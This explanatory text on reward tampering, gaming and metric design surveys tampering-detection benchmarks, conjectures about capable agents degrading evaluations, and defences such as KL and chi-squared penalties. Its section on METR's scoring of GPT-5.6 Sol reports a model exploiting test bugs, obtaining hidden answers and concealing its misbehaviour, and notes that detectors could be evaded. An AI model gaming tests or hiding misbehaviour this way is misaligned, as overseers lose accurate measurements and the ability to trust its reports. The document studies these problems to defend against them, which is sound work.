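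### Why more readings don't reveal the corruption

Like the ruler that had lost its first centimetre, a corrupted channel gives the same wrong reading every time.

Suppose the company sees only the altered log and considers two explanations for a perfect day: either all the patches worked, or the log shows a perfect day whether or not they did. A perfect reading is certain under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If the company thought them equally likely at the start, it should still think so after 1,000 perfect days.

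Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of true rewards and any channel that together produce the observed readings, replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the channel to compensate gives a second world with the same readings. In the log example, the true rewards were 0.75 with an intact log and 0 with an altered one. In the second world they are 0.25 and 1, so the supposedly intact log reads too high and the "altered" state is the better one. The agent can't tell which world it is in. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per day, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

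An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy would have earned. If every combination of true rewards and channels is possible, any agent, however it learns, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this result isn't surprising, because an unrestricted channel leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that an agent needs some outside assumption about the channel.

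Limiting the amount of corruption may not be enough. Suppose each of two states has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If it knows that at most one state is corrupt, it can rule out only one of the four possibilities, a true reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, because that would make both readings wrong. The second state may still have a true reward of 0. Everitt and colleagues also construct a class of problems with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. The agent has to judge states by their readings, and the state with the most promising reading may be corrupt.

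In the two-state problem, the agent could resolve the doubt if it could also observe each state's reward from the other state. Decoupled feedback is based on this idea.

Evidence from later in the causal chain can also help. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a fault that replaces only the reading of a quantity from one that replaces the process producing the quantity. A fault in the reading leaves the causal relations between the real quantities intact, while a fault in the process can affect everything that depends on the quantity. If all the assistant's patches had really started to work, customers would report fewer problems, which they would have no reason to do if only the log had changed. This evidence helps only as long as the assistant can't also interfere with the customers' reports.

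### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether several measurements together could expose tampering. They assumed that developers have two sets of examples. In the trusted set, people understand the system's actions well enough to know that the measurements are correct. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and in some of its examples every measurement is positive although the desired outcome didn't happen. The detector isn't given labels identifying these examples.

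In one of the four datasets, each example is a short program about a vault that initially holds a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" act on the vault, and three checks then look for signs of the diamond. The dataset has 5,000 trusted examples for training and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three checks were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone. The detectors had to score the real positives higher than the fake ones, which random scores would do half the time.

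Roger and colleagues started with language models that they had trained to predict the measurements, in the hope that such a model would also represent what had really happened. One of their techniques looked for the model's internal signs of tampering in examples where the measurements disagreed, since tampering with some of the checks but not others is likely to leave a mixed result. The techniques did much better on some datasets than on others:

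| Examples | What the detector had to determine | Techniques that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programs about a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | Will it reach the target? | Three |
| Texts with instructions for revising them | Does the text meet the last condition? | Two |
| Programs with test cases | Is the program correct? | None |

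Roger and colleagues say in one place that the vault results almost match those of a detector trained on the true answers, and in another that they don't come close. The safest reading is that the techniques detected something useful but weren't reliable.

The last dataset contains no tampering by the fresh-copy test, because running the same tests again would give the same result. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Detectors that failed on these programs might still detect altered tests. Roger and colleagues add that they would expect real tampering to include failed attempts that leave strong evidence, and neither of the last two datasets includes such attempts.

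The amount of evidence real tampering would leave depends on the agent's skill. Suppose an agent tampers with three sensors and succeeds with each one independently 80% of the time. About 48% of its attempts will then leave the sensors disagreeing. If it succeeds with each sensor 99% of the time, only about 3% will. A detector that learns from botched attempts would therefore have the fewest examples from the most skilful agents.

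Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves, and no agent in their experiments was trying to evade the detectors. Training an agent against a detector could select for tampering that the detector misses, just as training against a rater selects for faults that the rater misses.

Later results have been mixed. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, report competitive results on this benchmark without using the measurements from the untrusted set. This is encouraging for cases where those measurements are worthless, although Daniels and colleagues say the method still has important limitations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models' internal features to flag cases that differed from those in training. Some detectors did very well on some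 tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods might suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

### The conjecture about more capable agents

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build systems that corrupt the sensors. Greater capability makes both easier, so more capable agents could tamper either more or less.

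Wang and Huang conjecture that it shifts towards interference. They distinguish a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent neglects whatever a fixed evaluation omits, from a "Campbell regime", in which it puts some of its effort into making the evaluation worse. They explicitly exclude changes to the evaluator's code. Their agent instead makes the evaluation worse by producing work that is harder to assess, like the hard-to-read programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A fresh rater would find it just as hard to follow, so this is still gaming by the test above, though it can do as much damage as a broken instrument.

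Their results about fixed evaluations, discussed earlier, have proofs. The transition to the Campbell regime doesn't. It depends on two further assumptions:

- An evaluation never covers more qualities, and may cover fewer, as the agent becomes more capable. Wang and Huang's reason is that capable agents produce more complex work. This is plausible for long sequences of actions that nobody can follow, but a better programmer can also write clearer code.
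- An agent can deliberately reduce the evaluation's coverage by diverting effort from its work.

They then conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its effort into its work, because the first units of effort on each quality are so valuable. Above the threshold, returns to work have diminished so far that the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range just above the threshold in which a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off.

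Wang and Huang acknowledge one missing step, which is to show that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation changes steadily with capability. Without it, the agent could cross the threshold and later cross back. Suppose that an agent with B units of effort gets an honest score of √B, up to a maximum of 10, and that by spending 20 units it can confuse the evaluator into giving it 10 whatever it does. Suppose also that an agent with full marks does no further work. With fewer than 20 units it works honestly. Between 20 and 100 it confuses the evaluator, and the value of its work falls from about 4.5 to zero. Once it has 100 units, it can get full marks honestly and no longer gains anything from the confusion. This example has a capability trap, but the agent comes out at the other end. (In Wang and Huang's model quality has no maximum, but many real scores do, including a pass rate.)

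A second gap seems more serious. Wang and Huang assume that the benefit of manipulation grows with capability, but they don't derive this benefit from their main model. In that model, an agent loses by reducing the evaluation's coverage, because it stops getting rewards for the qualities no longer covered. The programmer with the bonus acted as if correctness had a weight of 1 and maintainability a weight of 0.2, and the best total she can achieve by those weights is 1.02. If she made correctness impossible to measure, its weight would also fall to 0.2 and her best total would be 0.28. Sabotage helps the agent only if the evaluator gives credit for work it can't assess, as the confused evaluator did above. Evaluators who reject anything they can't check would remove much of the benefit, but they would also reject some good work.

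### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026, cheating by a model made one of the best-known measures of AI progress almost unusable. Five years earlier, Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement-learning agents could not seriously tamper with their rewards.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in order to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallowed. On METR's standard set-up, the rate of detected cheating was higher than for any public model it had tested before. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

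| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, succeeding honestly on four, failing honestly on three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

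Each method measures something different. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts makes sense only if the model, without cheating, would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a high score by any means. NIST points out that loopholes can also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the instructions more closely.

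METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and reviewed METR's post before publication. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

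This is good evidence that cheating can ruin a measurement, but weaker evidence for Wang and Huang's conjecture. In METR's examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers but didn't change the tests, so this was gaming. A comparison with a single earlier record also can't show whether greater capability was the cause, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In August 2026, METR reported on agents that, in another OpenAI evaluation, seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

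METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which comes closer to tampering because it affects what evaluators can find out. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because detected cheating could fall either because models stopped cheating or because they learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule out the second explanation with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

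## Designing metrics that resist gaming

Protecting the tests and the log can prevent tampering, but gaming usually doesn't require access to either. Metric designers therefore have to make gaming harder or less rewarding by choosing what to measure, what to reveal and how to reward performance.

Manheim surveys strategies for designing metrics that people and institutions work under. Ideally a metric would be cheap, available, prompt, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt, but most protections against gaming make it worse in at least one of these ways. He therefore advises designers to spend more time on metrics that are more important or more likely to be manipulated. He supports the strategies mostly with reasoning and examples, and with few trials.

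### Settling the goal

No metric can track a goal that its designers haven't agreed on. Some members of a school board may want employable graduates, while others want curious adults or informed citizens. If they choose the graduation rate because nobody objects to it, they still disagree about the goal, and the rate may serve none of those aims well.

Manheim recommends holding a structured discussion before anyone picks a metric, and finding a compromise that everyone can accept if the goals conflict. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, would include the people the metric will affect most in the process. This approach assumes that an acceptable compromise exists, and it takes too much time for small decisions. It also fails if managers apply the agreed metric only when it supports a decision they have already made.

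The h-index shows what can happen without this step. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it as an easily computed measure of a scientist's cumulative contributions, and universities and funders now use it for tenure and grants. Someone with ten papers cited ten times each scores 10, but someone with three papers cited 5,000 times each scores 3. That ranking is sensible if the university wants steady output but not if it wants rare breakthroughs, and Manheim thinks "scientific output" is too vague a goal to settle the question.

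### Choosing indicators that cause the goal

The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term customer relationships. Customers may well open a second account because they like the bank, but getting them to open one won't improve their opinion of it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, intense pressure to increase cross-selling and an unethical sales culture led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts opened without customers' consent.

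An indicator that causes the goal is safer, because people who raise it also advance the goal. Manheim suggests writing down a "theory of change", which sets out how each step is supposed to lead to the next. This requires causal knowledge, which is often hard to get, as Miller and colleagues argued. The causal link may also depend on how people raise the indicator. Attending class helps a pupil who listens, but if a school rewards attendance, the extra pupils who come may sleep or disrupt the lesson.

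The better measure may also arrive too late. Manheim cites a report on automated vehicles that distinguishes leading measures, which are available early, from lagging ones, which are more precise and more closely tied to safety. A regulator that waited for enough crashes to compare two vehicles would have a better measure, but people would have been hurt in the meantime.

### Imagining the gaming in advance

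Before introducing a metric, its designers can run a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the metric has already failed and try to explain how. This addresses the gap between metric and goal that arises when the people measured think of something the designers didn't. In colonial Hanoi, an hour of this might have led officials to foresee that people would farm rats for the bounty.

A pre-mortem takes little effort, but it relies on participants being able to think like someone whose bonus depends on the metric. The people who will work under the metric probably know its weaknesses best, but they have a reason to keep quiet about them. Manheim adds that organisations often run these exercises badly.

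Designers can also overreact to the loopholes they find. Suppose a school measures teachers by their hours in the classroom, and its leaders foresee in a pre-mortem that teachers will spend less time planning lessons. The school could require a set number of planning hours, then a set number of meetings with colleagues, and so on. Each rule closes a loophole, but together the rules prevent teachers from choosing what would most help their own pupils.

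### Several measures that fail in different ways

If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't affect it. Adding even a crude measure of a neglected quality can help. The programmer with a bonus for correctness acted as if maintainability had a weight of 0.2, and her day's work was worth 1.18 instead of the ideal 1.41. If a rough measure of maintainability raises that weight to 0.5, her work is worth 1.34, and the company recovers about 70% of the loss.

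This assumes that she can't raise the rough measure without making the code more maintainable. As with combining raters and tests, it also matters that the measures don't share a weakness. Adding a science test does little about pupils who cheat on tests, and it takes up more class time.

Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work, integrity, and respect and mentoring. They also cite SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time horizons. They don't report whether either approach reduced gaming.

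More measures cost more to collect, and people may no longer know what to concentrate on. Combining them into one number makes comparison easier but can hide what matters, as in this invented example:

| | Better-off pupils | Poorer pupils | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 90 pupils, average 80 | 10 pupils, average 60 | 78 |
| School B | 50 pupils, average 82 | 50 pupils, average 64 | 73 |

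School B gets better results with both groups but has the lower average, because a larger share of its pupils are poorer. Manheim cites work by Liebowitz and Kelly that found similar reversals in education rankings of American states. Publishing each group's results separately avoids the problem, though a funder who must rank the schools still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### Keeping people uncertain

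The magazine U.S. News publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) report in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that some schools have responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raises their median test score, and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

An exam avoids some of this because pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who can't tell which part of a subject the exam will cover have to study all of it.

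Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that the programmer has one unit of effort for two tasks with square-root returns, and that she now cares only about her bonus. The company can afford to measure only one task. If it announces which one, she puts all her effort there, and the total value is 1. If the company instead tosses a coin after she has finished, her expected bonus is

½ × √(effort on the first task) + ½ × √(effort on the second task).

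An even split maximizes this and raises the total value to 1.41. She earns 0.71 whichever way the coin lands, down from 1 before, so the company would have to raise the bonus rate by 41% to pay her as much.

A secret choice works in the same way, except that the programmer's guess takes the place of the coin. If she thinks that the company will measure the first task with probability p, the total value is

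1/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

| How sure she is which task counts | Total value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A partial leak of a secret metric does limited damage, but leaks tend to grow as people see who gets rewarded. Manheim adds that managers whose own results depend on the score have a reason to reveal the metric. He thinks secrecy works best for a metric that the designer uses once and then changes, like exam questions.

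The coin toss helped because each task had diminishing returns to effort. If the value of each task instead equals the effort spent on it, every split gives the programmer an expected bonus of 0.5. She then has no reason to prefer an even split, so a company that needs both tasks done can't count on her to divide her effort evenly.

### When randomisation beats an open rule

Ederer and colleagues study a case where returns are linear but the worker dislikes risk. The employer wants two tasks done but doesn't know which one she finds easier. If the employer openly rewards both at the same rate, she does only the easier one. Their alternative is to let a coin toss decide which task earns the higher rate. She can then protect herself against an unlucky toss by doing some of each.

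In the simplest version, the other task earns nothing. If she does some of both, the difference between her efforts on the two tasks is

log λ / (r × β),

where λ is the cost to her of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r is her aversion to risk and β is the bonus rate. If λ is 1.25 and β is 1, their formulas give these results:

| Aversion to risk, r | Share of effort on the easier task |
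|---|---|
| 4 | 57% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

A worker who is not very risk-averse ignores the harder task, just as she would under the open rule. If she is more risk-averse, she balances her effort better, but the employer has to pay her for bearing the remaining risk.

Ederer and colleagues prove that some open rule does better than the coin when the employer knows which task the worker finds easier and can reward the harder one more. The same is true when she isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or when the employer's need for balance is no stronger than her preference for the easier task. An open rule also generally does better if she finds both tasks equally easy, but this assumes that an indifferent worker will choose the split her employer prefers.

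The results favour randomisation most clearly when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, when she is very averse to risk and the measures contain little error, or when the errors in the two measures are nearly the same. In each case, the employer must also care enough about balance between the tasks.

They compare the coin only with open rules that make pay proportional to measured performance. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated open rule could do better than the coin, but think it would be hard to describe and understand. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how real employees would respond to a bonus that depends on a coin toss.

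### Choosing the weights afterwards

An employer can also wait to choose the weights until it has seen the results. If it wants to pay as little as possible, it will give the higher weight to whichever task went worse, so neglecting either task lowers the worker's pay. A programmer whose bonus depends only on the worse of her two results does best by splitting her effort evenly, even if returns are linear and she doesn't mind risk. Ederer and colleagues found that this discretion is at least as good for the employer as the coin toss, because effort is more balanced and the worker bears less risk.

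However, workers may well feel cheated if their employer always picks the formula that pays them less. An employer could also use its discretion to favour a friend or justify a decision it had already made. Manheim suggests limiting the later choice to the weights, or to dropping measures that people have gamed. The designer should announce this procedure beforehand and let an uninvolved third party make the choice. Even with these safeguards, people have to wait longer to find out how they did, which makes the reward less effective.

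### Secrecy against fairness, trust and learning

People can reasonably object to losing money over a criterion they couldn't have known about. They could also object to a coin toss, because if the company tosses a coin for each programmer, two people who did the same uneven work may get different bonuses. A single toss for everybody would prevent that, but a programmer who did only the first task could still earn far more than one who did only the second.

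Secrecy also makes it harder for people to improve. A programmer who sees a low score but not what it measured doesn't know what to change, but if the company explains the score, she knows what to game. Manheim thinks this matters less when the purpose is to measure people, not motivate them, and they don't need to see the results. He also thinks public authorities face a higher standard of fairness than private firms, and the law sometimes requires them to be open.

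The conflict is much milder if the designer hides only the sample, as in the Gujarat back-checks. The company could publish the qualities it cares about and how it will select patches for inspection, but keep the selection itself secret. Afterwards it could show programmers the inspected patches and explain the scores so they could learn from them. This requires enough possible patches or questions that knowing the old ones doesn't reveal the new ones.

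Hiding the criterion itself is harder to defend. If a criterion would become worthless as soon as people knew it, meeting it probably doesn't help achieve the goal, and people will suffer for missing a standard that has little to do with good work.

### Adding human judgment

Automatic essay graders reward features such as sentence length and vocabulary. Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words can score well. The software also gave essays by students from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did, possibly because some of the text was memorised.

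People can notice qualities that no metric measures. In Manheim's example, programmers rate one another and so don't reward a colleague for fast but sloppy work. This assumes that raters can recognise good work and have time to look for it, which the earlier experiments with human raters give some reason to doubt.

Ratings also take time. If ten programmers each spend 20 minutes rating each of the other nine, one round takes 30 hours of work. People may try to please their raters or look busy, and if colleagues compete for a fixed pool of bonuses, each has a reason to mark the others down. Using ratings alongside numbers could limit gaming of both, as long as neither is simply based on the other.

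### Rewarding a standard instead of a maximum

A salesperson who earns more for every sale always has a reason to push one more customer. If she instead earns a fixed bonus for reaching a target, she loses that reason once she reaches it. Fixed targets therefore address the gap between metric and goal that comes from too much optimisation pressure.

Suppose the programmer's bonus for correctness stops growing at a set level. She still has the same professional pride in both qualities, so she puts any remaining effort where it does the most good:

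| Bonus for correctness | Correctness | Maintainability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Stops at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| Stops at 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The result depends heavily on her pride. If she cared only about the bonus, she would stop once correctness reached 0.71 and leave maintainability at zero, for a total of 0.71, compared with 1 under an uncapped bonus. A standard is therefore most useful for people who have some other reason to do good work, and the designer needs to know roughly where to set it.

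Even a minimum standard can put workers under strong pressure to game a metric. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, "Beta Corp.", that tracked its workers with a score called TechMetric. Low scorers risked missing out on promotions and faced remedial training, while a high score brought little beyond freedom from scrutiny. Workers gamed the score anyway, and managers told low scorers to get advice from colleagues who gamed it heavily. The company compared workers' scores with one another, so gaming by some could put others at risk. A fixed standard might have caused less trouble, although people just below it would still have had a strong reason to game.

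Limits can also turn into targets. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation about rules that cap airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to track those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left some crews more tired than before.

### Reviewing and replacing the measure

A metric may stop working as people learn to game it or conditions change. Regular reviews can catch this if they also look at evidence outside the metric. For instance, aggressive selling may raise this quarter's sales but reduce repeat sales later, so a review of quarterly sales could also check repeat sales. Replacing the metric may also reduce gaming for a while, because people have not had time to study the new one.

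Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more exact way to change the proxy over time. As Neth explains, they define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser should hold all the others constant. The optimiser then moves resources from where they add the least utility to where they add the most.

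The recommendation system from earlier started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. The four squares couldn't add up to more than 100, so another unit of revenue or engagement uses less of that limit than another unit of diversity or well-being. If the proxy is first revenue plus diversity, maximising it with the other two held constant brings revenue and diversity to 5.24 each and the total to 19.49. Switching to engagement plus well-being then brings those two to 4.74 each and the total to 19.97, just below the maximum of 20. With the fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement, the total ended at 14.1.

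Neth objects that this requires knowledge that designers lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. To find the right pair, the designer must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility. Somebody must also hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits, which is difficult if nobody can measure them. The guarantee that this process reaches the best state also depends on the compactness condition, which Neth considers implausibly strong.

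He considers a less demanding strategy of pursuing the best available proxy, stopping if things get worse, and then looking for a better one. (Developers can stop training an AI system early for the same reason.) This doesn't require measuring each attribute, only knowing whether true utility is rising or falling. The strategy doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, because things may get worse from the start.

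Neth thinks it can be hard to know even whether things are getting better or worse. The company would see correctness rise immediately, but might not discover for a year that nobody could maintain the code. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, in which case stopping could end a policy that was helping. An organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep a metric it knows is failing.

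His objection is strongest for qualities that nobody can observe at all. Many others can be observed but are too expensive to measure all the time. The company can't have a senior engineer examine every patch, but it could have one examine a random sample each quarter and use the result to decide whether to keep the metric. The sample would have to be fairly large. With 50 patches, the typical sampling error is about 6 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a fall from 80% working patches to 75%. With 1,000 patches, the error is a little over 1 point.

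### Doing without a metric

Sometimes every affordable metric would do more harm than good. Manheim argues that it is then better to leave something unmeasured, and so perhaps unmanaged, than to manage it badly. He cites research by Rasul and colleagues that found autonomy more effective than extensive measurement in civil services. This makes sense if many civil servants already want to do the work well. Without either that motivation or some other form of supervision, people may do less work, and managers may reward their favourites.

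An organisation can also keep a measure but stop tying rewards to it. For example, a company could use performance figures to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling, rather than to set bonuses. The figures can be a useful warning of a problem even if they don't show its cause. People have less reason to game a measure used this way, although they may still worry about how they look.

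The main danger is that someone later attaches a reward to the measure. Researchers found England's phonics check useful for identifying young pupils at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools. Psychiatric diagnoses have a similar problem in the United States, where insurers use them to decide which treatments to pay for. If an insurer covers treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety disorder, a clinician may record panic disorder for a patient with generalised anxiety so that the patient can afford care. This helps the patient, but the diagnosis may mislead anyone who later relies on it.

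## Designing reward signals for learning systems

A company that trains a coding assistant controls both the reward and how strongly the assistant responds to it. With a human programmer, it can set the bonus but not the strength of her response. During training, the company can stop early, keep the assistant close to familiar behaviour, give doubtful rewards less weight, or choose which actions a piece of feedback reinforces. The reward remains an imperfect proxy with all of these methods, and each leaves some source of error untouched.

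### KL penalties

Developers usually limit optimisation pressure with a KL penalty. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The model that does best by this formula gives each output its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

There is a weak guarantee if the errors are bounded. Suppose the difference between the proxy and the true reward always lies within a range of width M. A standard inequality, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* applies to this problem, shows that training can then widen the average gap by at most

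M × √(KL divergence / 2).

With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.08 nats, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. At 2 nats, the limit is 1, which is the whole range. Picking the best of 100 answers can produce a divergence of 3.6 nats. Heavy-tailed errors have no finite M, so the penalty can fail completely with them.

The effect of training also depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. In the same paper's example with five possible answers, the original model gives a worthless answer half the time, and average true quality is 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor answers, true quality rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as the KL penalty weakens. When the proxy instead overrates the common, worthless answer, true quality falls from the start. A KL penalty can slow that fall, but true quality is highest with no training.

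*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against an AI judge and used a larger judge as the gold measure. The trained models showed similar reward hacking with no penalty and with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Gao and colleagues had also found that the penalty brought no measurable gain on their gold measure.

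### Early stopping

Stopping early is simple, but the developer has to know when. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop from geometry, using the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in it.

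Training on the proxy at first moves roughly in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When training reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side in a direction that still raises the proxy. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's own direction, and after some turn it may start to lower the true reward.

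Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as

proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × (the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction).

If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once it gains proxy reward at less than half the full rate. Suppose a side turns the path 70° away from the proxy. The rate falls to cos 70°, or 0.34, and training stops. The true reward could lie up to 100° from the new path, in which case continuing would lose 0.17 per unit of distance. It could also lie only 40° away, in which case stopping gives up a gain of 0.77 per unit, but the rule has to allow for the worst case.

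Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when most runs had no fall to prevent, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

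The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If θ is larger than the developer thinks, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Estimating θ requires some independent access to the true reward, such as expert judgments, and the visit counts are also hard to compute for a large system.

### Staying where the proxy works

A limit on distance doesn't help much if the proxy was poor to begin with. The definition of reward hacking described earlier, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), therefore compares the result with a starting point, the base policy. It covers only proxies whose correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. In the example with five answers, the definition covers the proxy with rare errors, which has a correlation of 0.93 with true quality, but not the one with the common error, which has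 a correlation of −0.43.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise it block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. With both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

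rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [rise in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. Each situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

Suppose that r is 0.8, that proxy scores are normally distributed, and that training raises their average without changing their spread. The guarantee can then be compared with what would happen if the goal and the proxy were jointly normal:

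| Rise in the proxy | Guaranteed change in the goal | Change if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least +0.23 | +0.40 |
| 1 | at least +0.27 | +0.80 |
| 2 | could be as low as −2.99 | +1.60 |

The guarantee covers the worst arrangement of errors, so it holds only up to a rise of about 1.3, though the goal might keep improving well beyond that.

The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², which differs from the usual penalty in using χ² instead of the KL divergence and in taking a square root. χ² penalizes making rare outputs more likely much more heavily than KL does. Raising an output's probability from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 barely changes the KL divergence but adds about 10,000 to χ², so the trick that got around the KL penalty no longer works.

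The new penalty also applies to the situations the policy reaches, whereas the usual one compares only its choices in each situation. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. (For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.)

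In tests, the true reward was as follows, with higher numbers better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
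| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not run |

The gain over the usual penalty is large for insulin and small for the chatbot, where it is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method's results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A developer who can't see the true reward would have to estimate r, and might choose a worse strength. The penalty also discourages the best way to handle a pandemic if it is very different from the base policy, which may be why no penalty did nearly as well as training on the true reward in the pandemic task.

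### Acting on doubt

A developer can also try to find out where the reward is unreliable, for example by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance.

Suppose three reward models score one patch at 6, 6 and 6, and another at 10, 9 and 2. The second patch ranks higher by mean score, 7 to 6. The first ranks higher by lowest score, 6 to 2, and by the mean minus a tenth of the variance, 6 to 5.7.

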